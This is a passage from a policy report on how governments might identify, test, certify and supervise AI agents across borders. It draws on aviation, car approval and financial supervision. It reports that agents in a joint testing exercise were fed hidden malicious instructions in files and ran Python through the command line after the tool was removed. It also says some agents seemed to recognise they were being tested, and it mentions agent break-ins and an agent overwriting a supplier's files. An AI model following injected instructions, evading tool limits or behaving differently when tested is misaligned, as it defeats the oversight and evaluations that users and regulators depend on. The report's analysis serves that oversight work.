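A police request for legal assistance normally goes through a central office in each country, and then often to a foreign court, which orders the company to hand over the data. The most urgent risk is that the company deletes the data in the meantime. Australia and the United States both belong to the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, which lets one member ask another to preserve computer data for at least 60 days to allow time for a formal request. Someone in Australia still has to know the data exists and ask before the company deletes it.

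A faster route exists for serious crimes. Under an agreement in force since January 2024, Australian authorities can send some orders directly to American communications providers if the offence carries a possible sentence of at least three years. It is uncertain whether every AI developer would count as such a provider. EU countries have a quicker procedure among themselves, which Australia cannot use. From August 2026, an authority in one member state can order a service provider in another to hand over electronic evidence, normally within ten days.

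Data protection law may also slow a request. Supplier records usually contain names and phone numbers, so a log of the agent's work on them could contain personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation recognises a foreign authority's order to transfer such data only if the order is based on an international agreement, though a company may have another lawful ground for sending it. The company running the Irish data centre would therefore have good reason to wait for a request through official channels.

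A safety regulator that only wants to know why an agent misread some files could not use most of these procedures, and would depend on goodwill or on help from its foreign counterparts. The supplier could do better by requiring the Singapore firm, in a contract signed before it gets a login, to keep its agent's logs for a year and produce them after an incident. This would not help the victim of a break-in, who has no contract with the intruder.

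### Where the standards stand

International work on identifying agents is at an early stage. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, writes its security standards in a committee called Study Group 17. The group is responsible for X.509, the standard behind the certificates used by secure websites. Biometric Update reports that 25 of the group's more than 200 projects concern agents, up from eight a year earlier. The increase shows growing interest, but each project may take years to produce a standard, and some may never produce one.

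In July 2026 the ITU also launched a focus group on trust and identity for humans and agentic AI, backed by 54 governments. IT-Online's *New ITU initiative to build trust in AI behaviour and identity* (2026) lists the group's planned products, which include common definitions, technical designs for identifying agents, and criteria for assessing them continuously. The group cannot issue standards itself, so it hands its reports to Study Group 17 or other bodies, which may turn them into standards. The ITU scheduled the group's first meeting in Paris for 30 November and 1 December, and a second in Geneva for late January 2027. Debora Comparin, one of the chairs, wants to avoid the problems of digital identity for people, where national systems still work poorly together after years of effort.

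American work began earlier in the year but has also moved slowly. NIST published its draft paper in February. It proposed to demonstrate how companies could apply existing standards to agents, such as OAuth, which lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. By mid-November, NIST's cybersecurity centre had published a summary of the comments and was still collecting more, as NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* shows. (The "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term the page now uses for AI.)

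The American project would be of limited use to a foreign victim. It concentrates on agents that a business runs within its own systems, and Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. OpenAI's agent was this kind of external agent when it reached the Medicare portal. Even if the standards were complete, nobody would be obliged to use them. Governments still have to decide who must comply, who inspects and what the penalties are, as Biometric Update points out.

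### Agents with nobody to call

The scheme works best when a company runs the agent and responds when authorities contact it. Anyone can download an openly released model and run it on a rented server or at home, without the developer seeing any of the requests sent to it. If the trading firm had used such a model, the American part of the evidence would be missing. The firm would still be easy to find because its agent logged in with the firm's credentials. An open model might even help investigators, because they can run their own copy and see how it responds to the instructions in the log.

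An agent is hard to identify when it runs on an open model and its operator is hiding. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests a free automated service, like the one that gives websites security certificates, to issue IDs to people who run their own agents. This would keep honest users from being locked out, but criminals would not apply for IDs. Authorities could also ask the companies that rent out computers. Chan and colleagues think these companies could notice large deployments, which use a lot of computing power and could do the most damage. A single agent on somebody's own machine would probably go unnoticed, leaving investigators with traditional clues such as internet addresses and payments.

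An agent can also change hosts. Its instructions, memory and passwords are only data, so an operator could copy them from a server in Ireland to one in another country and resume the agent from the same point. Each host would then have records of only part of what the agent did. An ID tied to the operator rather than the machine would survive the move. Records of chip use might show that a machine was busy, but not that the same agent had arrived. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends that a reloaded agent keep its old ID or link to it, but notes that a user could avoid the link by copying the old conversation into a new session by hand.

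A false ID could be worse than none, because it might lead the Australian authority to accuse the wrong company. A thief with the trading firm's private key could make a different agent's requests look like the firm's, and the signature would be valid. Chan and colleagues therefore advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence. The firm's log should help to clear the firm if it contains no matching request, provided the firm had sent the log's fingerprints to an outsider before the dispute began.

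Even an honest operator's agents can send unsigned requests. An AI company could make its network sign every request that its agents send out, including those sent during tests, but an agent that found an unapproved route to the internet would send its requests unsigned. A missing signature might alert a careful website if most legitimate agents signed their requests, but at present it means very little.

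### Privacy and anonymous use

Records of an agent's actions often show what its user wanted. If people use agents to look for a doctor, a lawyer or a new job, the logs could reveal more about them than their browsing history does. An agent ID that stays the same from site to site would let companies track the user much as advertising cookies do, even if the ID contained no name. Chan and colleagues also warn that governments could force companies to reveal who is behind an agent, and that businesses could use IDs to rank customers and unfairly deny some of them service.

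How much privacy people lose depends on the design. *AICID* (2026) describes a prototype registry that gives each AI system contributing to research a public profile naming its model and its human operator. Public profiles suit scientific papers, whose authors are normally named anyway, but they would be dangerous for a dissident using an agent to read foreign news. A trusted intermediary could instead hold the names and release one only for a good reason. Regulators could do much of their routine work with totals or with records stripped of names.

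This protection is weaker across borders. If authorities in every country could ask the intermediary for a name, the user's safety would depend on the least scrupulous government. Nationality is particularly sensitive. A register of users' nationalities might have spared most customers the 18-day shutdown of Fable 5, but it would also have made it easier to exclude people by nationality.

The original proposal recommends only limited experiments with IDs and would still let agents without one use online services. A sensible rule would base a user's claim to anonymity on what the agent can do to other people. A company whose agent can change a supplier's files or move large sums has little claim to anonymity, and it usually has to identify itself to get that access. Someone whose agent only reads public web pages has a much stronger claim. If a foreign authority wants that person's name, a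 court in the user's own country should decide whether to release it.

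## Could one country rely on another's safety tests and approvals?

One country can rely on another's tests of a model for some purposes, as long as it can see how the testers got their results. Relying on a foreign approval of an agent would be much riskier, because the agent in use may have different tools, instructions or software from the one that was approved. An agent's ID could include a link to a test certificate, but the Australian supplier would still have to decide whether to trust the certificate.

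Other industries use mutual recognition, an agreement by which one state accepts another's tests or approvals as its own. This spares manufacturers from repeating tests in every country and lets small countries use the work of larger regulators. Aviation has the best-known system, but the closest precedent for AI agents is newer and covers self-driving cars.

### How countries accept each other's aircraft

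A new airliner needs two approvals. The aviation authority in the manufacturer's country examines the design, including the results of ground and flight tests, and issues a type certificate. The country that registers an individual aircraft then issues it a certificate of airworthiness. Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, other countries must treat the certificate of airworthiness as valid if the requirements behind it meet the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). An airliner registered in Kenya can therefore land in Paris without French engineers first checking its design.

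The treaty gives countries more freedom to decide which foreign aircraft designs they will register. Most authorities settle this in bilateral agreements. The importing authority concentrates on the aircraft's new or unusual features and accepts the exporting authority's findings on the rest. The United States and the EU have worked this way under an agreement since 2011.

All of this depends on each authority doing its job, so ICAO audits the authorities. Since 1999 its auditors have checked whether governments have adequate aviation laws, enough qualified inspectors and working procedures for licensing and enforcement. If a government lets an airline fly without meeting the minimum standards and does not correct this promptly, ICAO warns its other members. ICAO cannot ground airlines, but its members can act on the warning. It issued one about Thailand in June 2015, and in December the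 American regulator downgraded the country's safety rating, which stopped Thai airlines from opening new routes to the United States until the downgrade ended in 2025.

Governments have not agreed on a minimum standard for AI that an auditor could apply. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the American think tank CSIS, finds that the EU's rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law. A European official would therefore have good reason to refuse if a developer asked them to accept compliance with Californian law as equivalent to compliance with EU rules.

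Aviation regulators are also still working out how to certify AI. Barr and Imroz (2025) report in *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation industry* that the EU's aviation authority planned its guidance on fully autonomous machine learning for 2028. Aviation is therefore a better precedent for how authorities learn to trust each other than for how they should test an agent.

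### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and other authorities accepted its work. The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

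The FAA had long let Boeing employees do much of its certification work, as American law permits. During development, Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful. A joint review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the certification documents lacked an evaluation of MCAS as a complete and integrated function. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the system. The foreign authorities had relied on the FAA, which had relied on an incomplete account from Boeing.

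An ICAO audit would probably not have caught this, because the auditors do not repeat the analysis of a particular design. They check whether an authority has the staff and procedures to certify aircraft, and the FAA had more of both than almost any other authority.

Other countries could at least stop relying on the US approval of the Boeing 737 MAX quickly. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash and the EU a day later, both before the United States. When the FAA cleared a modified version in November 2020, the EU's authority carried out its own review and waited until January 2021. Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights with it only in January 2023. Mutual recognition survived because each country had kept the power to stop the aircraft in its own airspace. Australia would need the same power over an AI agent with a foreign certificate, but it would be harder to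 use because agents operating in a country are harder to detect than aircraft in its airspace.

### Approving a car that drives itself

Under a 1958 UN agreement, a carmaker can have a vehicle or part approved in one member country, and the other members that apply the same regulation must accept the approval. If a country finds vehicles on sale that differ from the approved type, it informs the authority that approved them and may ban their sale until the manufacturer corrects the fault. The United States, Canada and China are outside this agreement but belong to a 1998 one, which produces common technical rules without requiring members to accept each other's approvals.

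On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted rules for fully automated driving under both agreements. Regulation 185, the version with mutual recognition, covers cars, buses, lorries and some small four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The parallel technical regulation takes effect in each country only when that country writes it into its own rules, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected the new framework to enter into force about a month after the vote. But governments have six months to object to a new regulation under the 1958 agreement, so Regulation 185 will probably enter into force in early 2027.

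A manufacturer that wants approval has to satisfy the authority in several ways:

- It must run a safety management system, which means set procedures for finding and reducing risks from design until the last vehicle leaves the road. Auditors check this system.
- It must present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The evidence comes from simulations, test tracks and real roads, and the simulations themselves must meet standards of credibility.
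- It must monitor how its vehicles perform once they are in use and report the results.
- Each vehicle must record safety-relevant data and keep it available for oversight.

According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, an automated driving system must drive at least as well as a competent and careful person.

These requirements leave a lot to the approving authority's judgement. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with a pass mark. That suits a system that will meet situations nobody listed in advance. But checking another authority's verdict on a safety case might mean reading thousands of pages, whereas a foreign regulator can repeat a brake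 test in an afternoon. The FIA, the international motoring federation, also cautions in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that the rules are the beginning of a framework and do not definitively validate the technology.

Much of this could carry over to agents that do a fixed job. A developer could write a safety case for an agent that only tidies supplier records with a named set of tools, and an authority could compare the agent with a competent and careful clerk. Reed and colleagues suggested a similar human standard for agents. A general-purpose agent is harder to assess. A driving system has one job, on roads its maker can specify, but the maker of a general-purpose agent doesn't know whether the next customer will ask it to book a hotel or rewrite a payroll program.

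### What happened when governments tested the same model

AI's closest equivalent to a community of certifying authorities is a network of government institutes founded in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the network dropped "AI safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator (UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The network develops testing methods but has no power to approve anything.

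Its first exercise shows how much results can vary before agents even come into it. In autumn 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each gave Llama 3.1 405B, an openly released chat model, the same public tests. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these scores:

| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, before correction (% correct) | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
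| School mathematics, after correction (% correct) | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension (score out of 100) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The difference in mathematics came from how each institute's software picked the answer out of the model's text and how long it let the model reason. The institutes found the cause only by sharing code and reading one another's transcripts. A government that had received only Singapore's first score would have underestimated the model by six points. On the reading test, the model scored higher for the Americans because they had given it more detailed instructions and asked it to reason step by step, not because anyone had made a mistake.

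The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran a second exercise on languages, described in its *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), and then turned to testing agents in mid-2025. All the members except the United States took part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of two sets of tests.

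Singapore led the first set of tests, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models worked as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The tools were simulated, so no real money or data moved. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, and an agent passed by refusing outright. In others the request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden malicious instruction that the agent had to ignore. Other requests were ambiguous, such as one to email a person whose name matched several contacts, and the agent could pass by asking which one.

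The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. In the earlier exercise, which used conversations instead of actions, the best results reached about 99%. The tasks and models differed, so the drop only suggests that acting safely is harder than answering safely. Many failures also happened because the agents weren't capable enough, and in English they failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

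The institutes had human reviewers mark the results and compared those marks with the verdicts of two other models. One model disagreed with the reviewers on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. Both were usually too lenient. This matters for recognition because automated marking is the only affordable way to test on a large scale, and two countries using different models as judges could reach opposite conclusions about the same behaviour.

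For the second set, on hacking skill, Britain, the EU and Australia ran two open models through 119 exercises from two public collections. They began with identical settings and then changed one at a time. The choice of collection made the biggest difference: the stronger model solved about two-thirds of the exercises in one and about a tenth of those in the other. A certificate that reported only "hacking ability" would therefore contain little information. The main findings compare settings, not laboratories, so they don't show how much the three institutes would have disagreed if each had designed its own test.

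In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first shared guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which could in time become the basis of a common standard. Under the guidance, evaluators should use the same marking criteria for every model but may vary the instructions to find out the most a model can do. It does not cover tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, or the interpretation of results. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network's members will give agents particular attention next.

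### Why an agent's result travels badly

An agent's test result applies to the model together with the tools and permissions it had during the test. Suppose Singapore's institute had tested the trading firm's agent with permission to read files and found it safe. Australia still would not have known what the agent would do with permission to overwrite them. Removing a tool also does not always stop an agent from doing what the tool allowed. When the testers in the joint exercise removed the tool for running Python programs, the agents often ran Python through the command line instead. An approval that correctly listed the permitted tools would still have been wrong about what the agents could do.

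A good safety result can also mislead if the model is weak in the language tested. The Canadian institute found that the smaller model passed 8 percentage points more of the sensitive-information tasks in Farsi than in English. Its researchers suspect that the model was worse at following the harmful instructions in Farsi, not more cautious. They expect it to become less safe in Farsi as its command of the language improves. A country that accepted the good result might therefore get a more dangerous product from an update that improved the model's Farsi.

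Faults in the test environment can also be mistaken for weaknesses in the agent. The instructions for one hacking exercise gave the wrong name for a file the agents had to open, and this typo caused four out of ten attempts to fail. If a test is meant to show that an agent is too weak to be dangerous, such faults make the agent look safer than it is.

Chance adds to the uncertainty. The larger model's average pass rate was 46%. At that rate, two institutes that each drew a fresh set of 156 similar tasks could easily get results 11 percentage points apart for the same agent. Seah and colleagues ran each combination of model and language only once and warn against drawing strong conclusions from small differences. If two countries required a pass rate of, say, 50%, the same agent would often pass in one and fail in the other.

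Test results also go out of date, because a developer can update a model every few weeks and a deployer can rewrite an agent's instructions in a minute. An aircraft manufacturer needs approval for significant changes to a certified design. MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, contributed to two fatal crashes after Boeing expanded it with too little scrutiny. Retesting an agent after every change would be impractical, but an authority could require a new test only when the model, the tools or the permissions change, and give every approval an early expiry date.

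The hardest problem is that an agent may behave differently when it recognises a test. In the English tasks, reviewers counted at least two cases for one model and five for the other in which the agent appeared to know it was in a simulation. One agent produced a false identity and advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically". These were weak models in crude simulations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which draws on more than 100 contributors, describes behaviour that undermines control as a major practical challenge to safety testing and lists awareness of being tested as an example.

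Car regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen programmed about 11 million diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and to clean their exhaust fully only while it lasted. European countries had accepted one another's approvals of these cars for years, so cheating one country's test was enough to sell them across Europe. Measurements on ordinary roads exposed the deception, and the EU later added road tests to its approval procedure. Volkswagen's engineers planned to cheat, whereas an AI model may learn in training to behave differently when tested, without anyone intending it. The remedy is much the same in both cases, which is to check behaviour outside the official test. This is a good reason to copy the part of Regulation 185 that requires monitoring in use.

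### Who gets to see the model

A government also needs access to a model to test it. In most countries that access depends on the developer, and in 2026 it turned out to depend on the developer's government as well.

The early arrangements were voluntary. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the U.S. AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release. The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Britain's institute had already tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release that summer, and later became the best-funded government body that regularly evaluates such models.

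In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American authorities had judged them secure. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its position, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the next day that the institute could test the latest models before release. Accounts differ on how binding the restriction was. The Bloomberg story *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, carried by NDTV Profit, describes a policy that required White House approval, while Reuters, in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), calls it a request to the companies.

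Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. When a reporter asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". If Britain, with the best-funded institute and a close alliance with the United States, can lose its access for weeks, Kenya or Australia can hardly count on having any. The European Commission is better placed because it has a legal right to evaluate models.

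For countries without their own access, the obvious alternative would be to recognise American results. NIST (2026), the American institute's parent agency, says it will use the network to argue for American interests as well as high standards of measurement. Those aims are often compatible, but a foreign government would want to see the test records before relying on a favourable report about an American product.

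### Who should do the testing?

Government institutes or private auditors could run the safety tests. Outside evaluators could also work inside the company, as METR did for eleven weeks at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | How it gets access | What it can offer other countries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | By agreement with the developer, or by law in the EU | Results it can share directly with other governments | Its own government may restrict what it tests or shares |
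| Licensed auditor | The developer hires it, possibly because a law requires an audit | One report for use in several countries | It depends on the companies it audits for its income |
| Evaluator inside the company | By contract with the developer | Evidence about systems the company has not released | The company may control what it can publish |

American state legislators have shown most interest in auditors. The 2025 version of California's SB 813 proposed that the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and offered developers of certified systems some protection in lawsuits. This protection would give developers a reason to seek certification voluntarily, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. Another Californian bill, AB 1405, proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and that people be able to report them for misconduct. Enrolment makes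 auditors easier to find and remove, but doesn't prove that they can test an agent. Illinois has taken up outside audits in SB 315.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, proposes a federal version that would set minimum standards for the safety frameworks developers publish, require independent checks on whether developers meet them, and give the government a confidential view of frontier models that companies use internally. This confidential view would matter to other countries because an approval at the point of sale would not have covered the internal tests behind the Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins.

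Boeing's history shows the danger of relying on people the manufacturer pays. But government inspectors alone would have struggled too, because Boeing's engineers understood the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA. Frontier AI developers likewise understand their systems better than regulators do, so some evaluators will probably have to work inside the companies. A foreign government could rely on these evaluators more if someone other than the developer appointed them, and if they could report to an authority without the developer editing their reports. METR's contract with Anthropic did not go that far. It would also help if one evaluator came from another country. Foreign authorities took part in the review of the 737 MAX, but only after the crashes.

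### Notification instead of approval, and the burden on small firms

Everything so far assumes that an authority approves a system before it goes on sale. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University proposes that developers instead notify the authority confidentially, without having to wait for a licence. This would protect trade secrets and avoid asking officials to certify something that nobody can yet test reliably. *AI Model Registries* (2024) similarly proposes a government register of models, with design principles to keep the burden of registration low.

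The United States may be moving towards licensing AI models without a law requiring it. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration then cleared it for a broad launch in July 2026. The think tank regards this as government approval in practice. Other countries could recognise such an approval only if they knew what standard officials had applied.

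Notification gives a foreign government no verdict to recognise, and if the notice is confidential, the countries where the agent will work may never see it. Singapore and Australia would benefit only if the American authority could share the notice with them in confidence. Even then, they would learn only that a system exists and whom to call about it, and would have to judge the risk themselves. That is a modest gain, but it would be easier to agree on than a common test, and governments could start with it.

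The burden on small developers is the strongest practical argument for both mutual recognition and notification. A company with twenty employees that sells one agent in ten countries cannot pay for ten sets of tests, and a safety case or an audited management system costs it far more per customer than it costs OpenAI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to apply frontier rules to large AI developers as companies, rather than to particular models or uses. This would exempt all small firms, even one that gives a powerful agent careless permissions, as the Singapore trading firm did.

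Car regulation suggests a way to share the work. Under the 1958 agreement, authorities approve parts such as tyres and headlights separately, and a small carmaker can buy approved ones. Similarly, a large developer could have its model evaluated once for use in many countries, and the firms that build agents on it would test only what they add. But parts that look acceptable separately can be dangerous together, as the 737 MAX showed, so somebody has to test the finished system with the permissions it will have in use.

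For the supplier's records, Australia could have accepted the American results on the model and asked the Singapore firm for one more test, a trial run on copies of the files in which the model had the same rights to change them as it had with the originals. The trial would have taken one night, and it would have been easy to see the next morning that several hundred copies had been overwritten.

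## Which tools of financial supervision transfer to AI agents?

Regulators' limits on automated trading would transfer to AI agents fairly well, as would the reviews in which governments assess each other's efforts to stop money laundering. Tools that depend on a bank's balance sheet or a central marketplace would transfer badly. Most financial supervision happens after a firm is licensed, so it suits a product that changes every few weeks better than aircraft approval does.

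### Several authorities, one bank

A bank that operates in many countries answers to several authorities. The home authority, in the country of the bank's headquarters, oversees the whole group. It examines consolidated accounts, which combine the figures of every office and subsidiary, so that the bank cannot hide a loss by moving it abroad. Host authorities oversee the bank's business in their own countries. They have more control over a subsidiary, which is a separate company with its own licence and capital, than over a branch, which is legally part of the parent.

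These authorities meet in a college of supervisors, which the home authority usually chairs. They share what their inspectors have found, divide up the work and agree on how to reach each other in a crisis. The college normally has no powers of its own, so each member acts under its own law.

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) did business in about 70 countries without an effective home supervisor. A holding company in Luxembourg owned two main banks, one registered there and the other in the Cayman Islands, while the managers worked largely from London. Luxembourg's supervisor was nominally in charge, but almost all the business was outside its jurisdiction. The two banks had different auditors until 1987, which helped the managers hide losses and fictitious loans. Supervisors from several countries formed a college in the late 1980s, but each saw only part of the group,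 which was deceiving all of them. The authorities closed BCCI on 5 July 1991, after its auditors reported massive fraud to the Bank of England.

A year later the Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors agree on common standards for banks, concluded that every international bank should have a capable home authority that supervises it as a group and can get information from its foreign offices. It also said that the home and host authorities should both consent before a bank opens in a new country, and that a host may restrict the bank or keep it out if it finds that these conditions are not met.

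Knowledge of OpenAI's 2026 incidents was similarly scattered. An American authority responsible for supervising OpenAI as a whole could have asked in July, right after the Hugging Face attack, whether the company's agents had broken in anywhere else.

Sharing partial views may not be enough even when everyone is honest. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), by three researchers at the Spanish bank Santander, shows that every agent in a group can pass its own check while the group breaks a rule. Suppose two groups of loan applicants are equally creditworthy, with an average score of 60, but one has a shorter credit history. Each agent subtracts 5 points for ordinary uncertainty and 15 for a short history, then approves anyone who still has at least 50. Each agent passes its check because it treats equal final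 scores equally. Yet the average applicant with a long history gets a loan and the average applicant with a short one does not. The paper supports this with simulations, but its proposed remedy, which includes monitoring the agents' combined results, is untested in a real bank.

### Where an AI developer differs from a bank

If supervisors treated the American developer in the supplier files example as a bank, the main roles would look like this:

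| In banking | Nearest equivalent for the developer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Home authority | An American federal agency | A legal duty to supervise the developer's work worldwide |
| Host authority | Authorities in Singapore and Australia | In many countries, a local subsidiary |
| Capital requirement | Compulsory insurance, or money set aside for claims | An agreed way to estimate the possible loss |
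| Consolidated accounts | One record of tests, incidents and agents in use | Common rules for keeping it, and access to customers' logs |
| College of supervisors | Regular meetings about one developer | Members with similar powers |

A host authority supervises a foreign bank through its local subsidiary, whose managers it can question and whose assets it can freeze. An AI developer can sell access to its model over the internet without having local managers or assets. A government could require developers to set up a subsidiary before selling there, but small developers might then avoid small countries.

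Capital requirements make a bank's owners bear its losses first. Under the Basel rules, a bank that makes an ordinary business loan of $100 million must hold at least $8 million of capital against it, before extra buffers. Supervisors can set this figure because they have long records of how often borrowers fail to repay. Nobody has comparable records of the losses caused by AI agents with access to other people's computer systems. Compulsory insurance would at least give victims someone to claim from, but insurers would lack the same data and might charge too much or refuse cover.

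The missing accounts are harder to replace. When one bank lends to another, both record the loan under common accounting rules, and outside auditors check their books. No common rules or outside auditors connect the developer's records to the Singapore trading firm's logs. The trading firm is also a customer outside the developer's corporate group, so even an excellent home authority for the developer would have seen only half of what led to the overwriting.

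Officials' powers and mandates also differ. A former OECD official argues in IPS Journal that the Basel Committee works because its members have roughly the same mandate, and that AI has no equivalent. The few countries with an AI ministry have not given it the capacity to investigate or punish companies. A supervisory college for one developer might include both the EU's AI Office, which can impose fines, and an Australian institute that can only run tests. Even so, its members could immediately exchange the names and night-time telephone numbers that Australian officials lacked in September.

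### How the Financial Action Task Force works

Banks also have to monitor their customers. The rules for this come largely from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to combat money laundering. It has about 40 members, and regional bodies extend its standards to more than 200 countries and territories. FATF has no treaty basis and cannot impose fines.

FATF expects governments to write its 40 recommendations into national law. The recommendations cover, for example, how banks check who their customers are, how long they keep records and when they report suspicious transactions.

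Governments then review one another. According to FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*, a review takes up to 18 months. FATF's president appoints a team of experts from other countries, and the country under review has no say. The team spends about four months checking the country's laws against each recommendation. It then visits the country to find out whether the laws produce results in eleven areas, and the country has to prove that they do. The members discuss the draft together but can overrule the experts only by consensus, so one or two friendly governments cannot overturn a bad rating. Powerful countries are reviewed too. FATF adopted its latest report on the United States in October 2026 and planned to publish it in December, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

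FATF may put a country with bad results on a public list. FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions* gives several triggers, such as failing 20 or more of the 40 recommendations, or a low rating for results in at least six of the eleven areas. The country normally gets a year to improve. If it does not, FATF draws up an action plan with the government and adds the country to the list of those that have promised to fix their faults, commonly called the grey list. FATF warns about the worst cases in a black list, which in October 2026 consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

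The pressure on grey-listed countries comes mostly from private banks. FATF does not ask for sanctions against these countries, and National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* advises American banks that a grey listing alone does not require closer checks on every customer with a connection to the country. But a bank in Frankfurt that processes payments for a bank in a listed country may decide the business is no longer worth the risk. Morse's *The Bankers' Blacklist* describes how banks move business away and the listed country's own banks then lobby their government for new laws.

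### What a listing changes

Listing probably reduces the money flowing into a country, although estimates of the size vary. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, found a statistically significant fall in capital inflows, averaging 7.6% of GDP. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a later study from the Inter-American Development Bank, found that inflows fell by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. It also compared inflows just before and just after FATF announced its decisions, and found a drop of 1.2–1.4 percentage points. The effect on outflows was smaller and less certain.

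It is harder to establish whether this loss makes governments reform. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, called the evidence that markets enforce the lists "mixed at best" and criticized most research for relying on anecdotes. The newer estimates partly address that criticism, but they measure money rather than changes in law. Of the 112 countries and territories that FATF had publicly identified by October 2024, 85 had made the required reforms and left the process, according to SAMIFIN's *Black and grey" lists*, a page from Madagascar's financial intelligence agency. Some of them might have reformed without being identified, and FATF itself decides whether a country's reforms are sufficient.

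FATF's own figures are the best evidence for the complaint that countries comply on paper. FATF (2022) reported that 76% of countries had satisfactorily put its recommendations into law, up from 36% in 2012. The results were far worse:

- Of 120 countries reviewed, 97% had low or moderate ratings for how well private firms prevented money laundering.
- Only 10% supervised those firms effectively.
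- About half had adequate laws against anonymous shell companies, but only 9% applied them with substantial success.

After three decades of reviewing countries, FATF concluded that many governments took a "tick box" approach, and it now gives more weight to results.

Much of the harm from listing falls on poor countries. When banks leave a listed country to avoid trouble, they also cut off honest customers, and U4, an anti-corruption resource centre, warns that low-income countries may also lose foreign aid. Few of these countries can produce good results quickly. FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said in October 2026 that 84% of the results assessed in the world's least developed countries had the lowest rating. FATF changed its criteria to concentrate on its members, on rich countries and on countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets (FATF, 2024). It normally leaves out the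 least developed countries unless they pose a significant risk, and expects the change could halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists.

A similar review for AI could ask each government whether it has an authority that can make a company stop an agent, and whether foreign officials can reach that authority at night. Reviewers could check the answer by sending a test request at three in the morning and timing the response. This test would be harder to satisfy with paperwork than many of FATF's questions. Nobody knows how much money criminals launder, so FATF has to infer success from indirect signs such as prosecutions.

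The pressure that follows a bad review would be much harder to reproduce. Banks take FATF's lists seriously partly because their own regulators punish them for handling criminal money. HSBC, for example, paid about $1.9 billion in 2012 to settle American charges over money laundering and sanctions. Cloud companies and AI developers could refuse customers from a country that ignores requests for help, or check them more closely, but they would have little reason to give up sales unless the law held them responsible for careless customers. If the law did, they might drop whole countries, as banks have done, and a software firm in a poor country would lose access to agents because of its government's failings.

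### Trading programs and the Knight Capital case

Financial regulators also have years of experience with software that acts faster than people can follow. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

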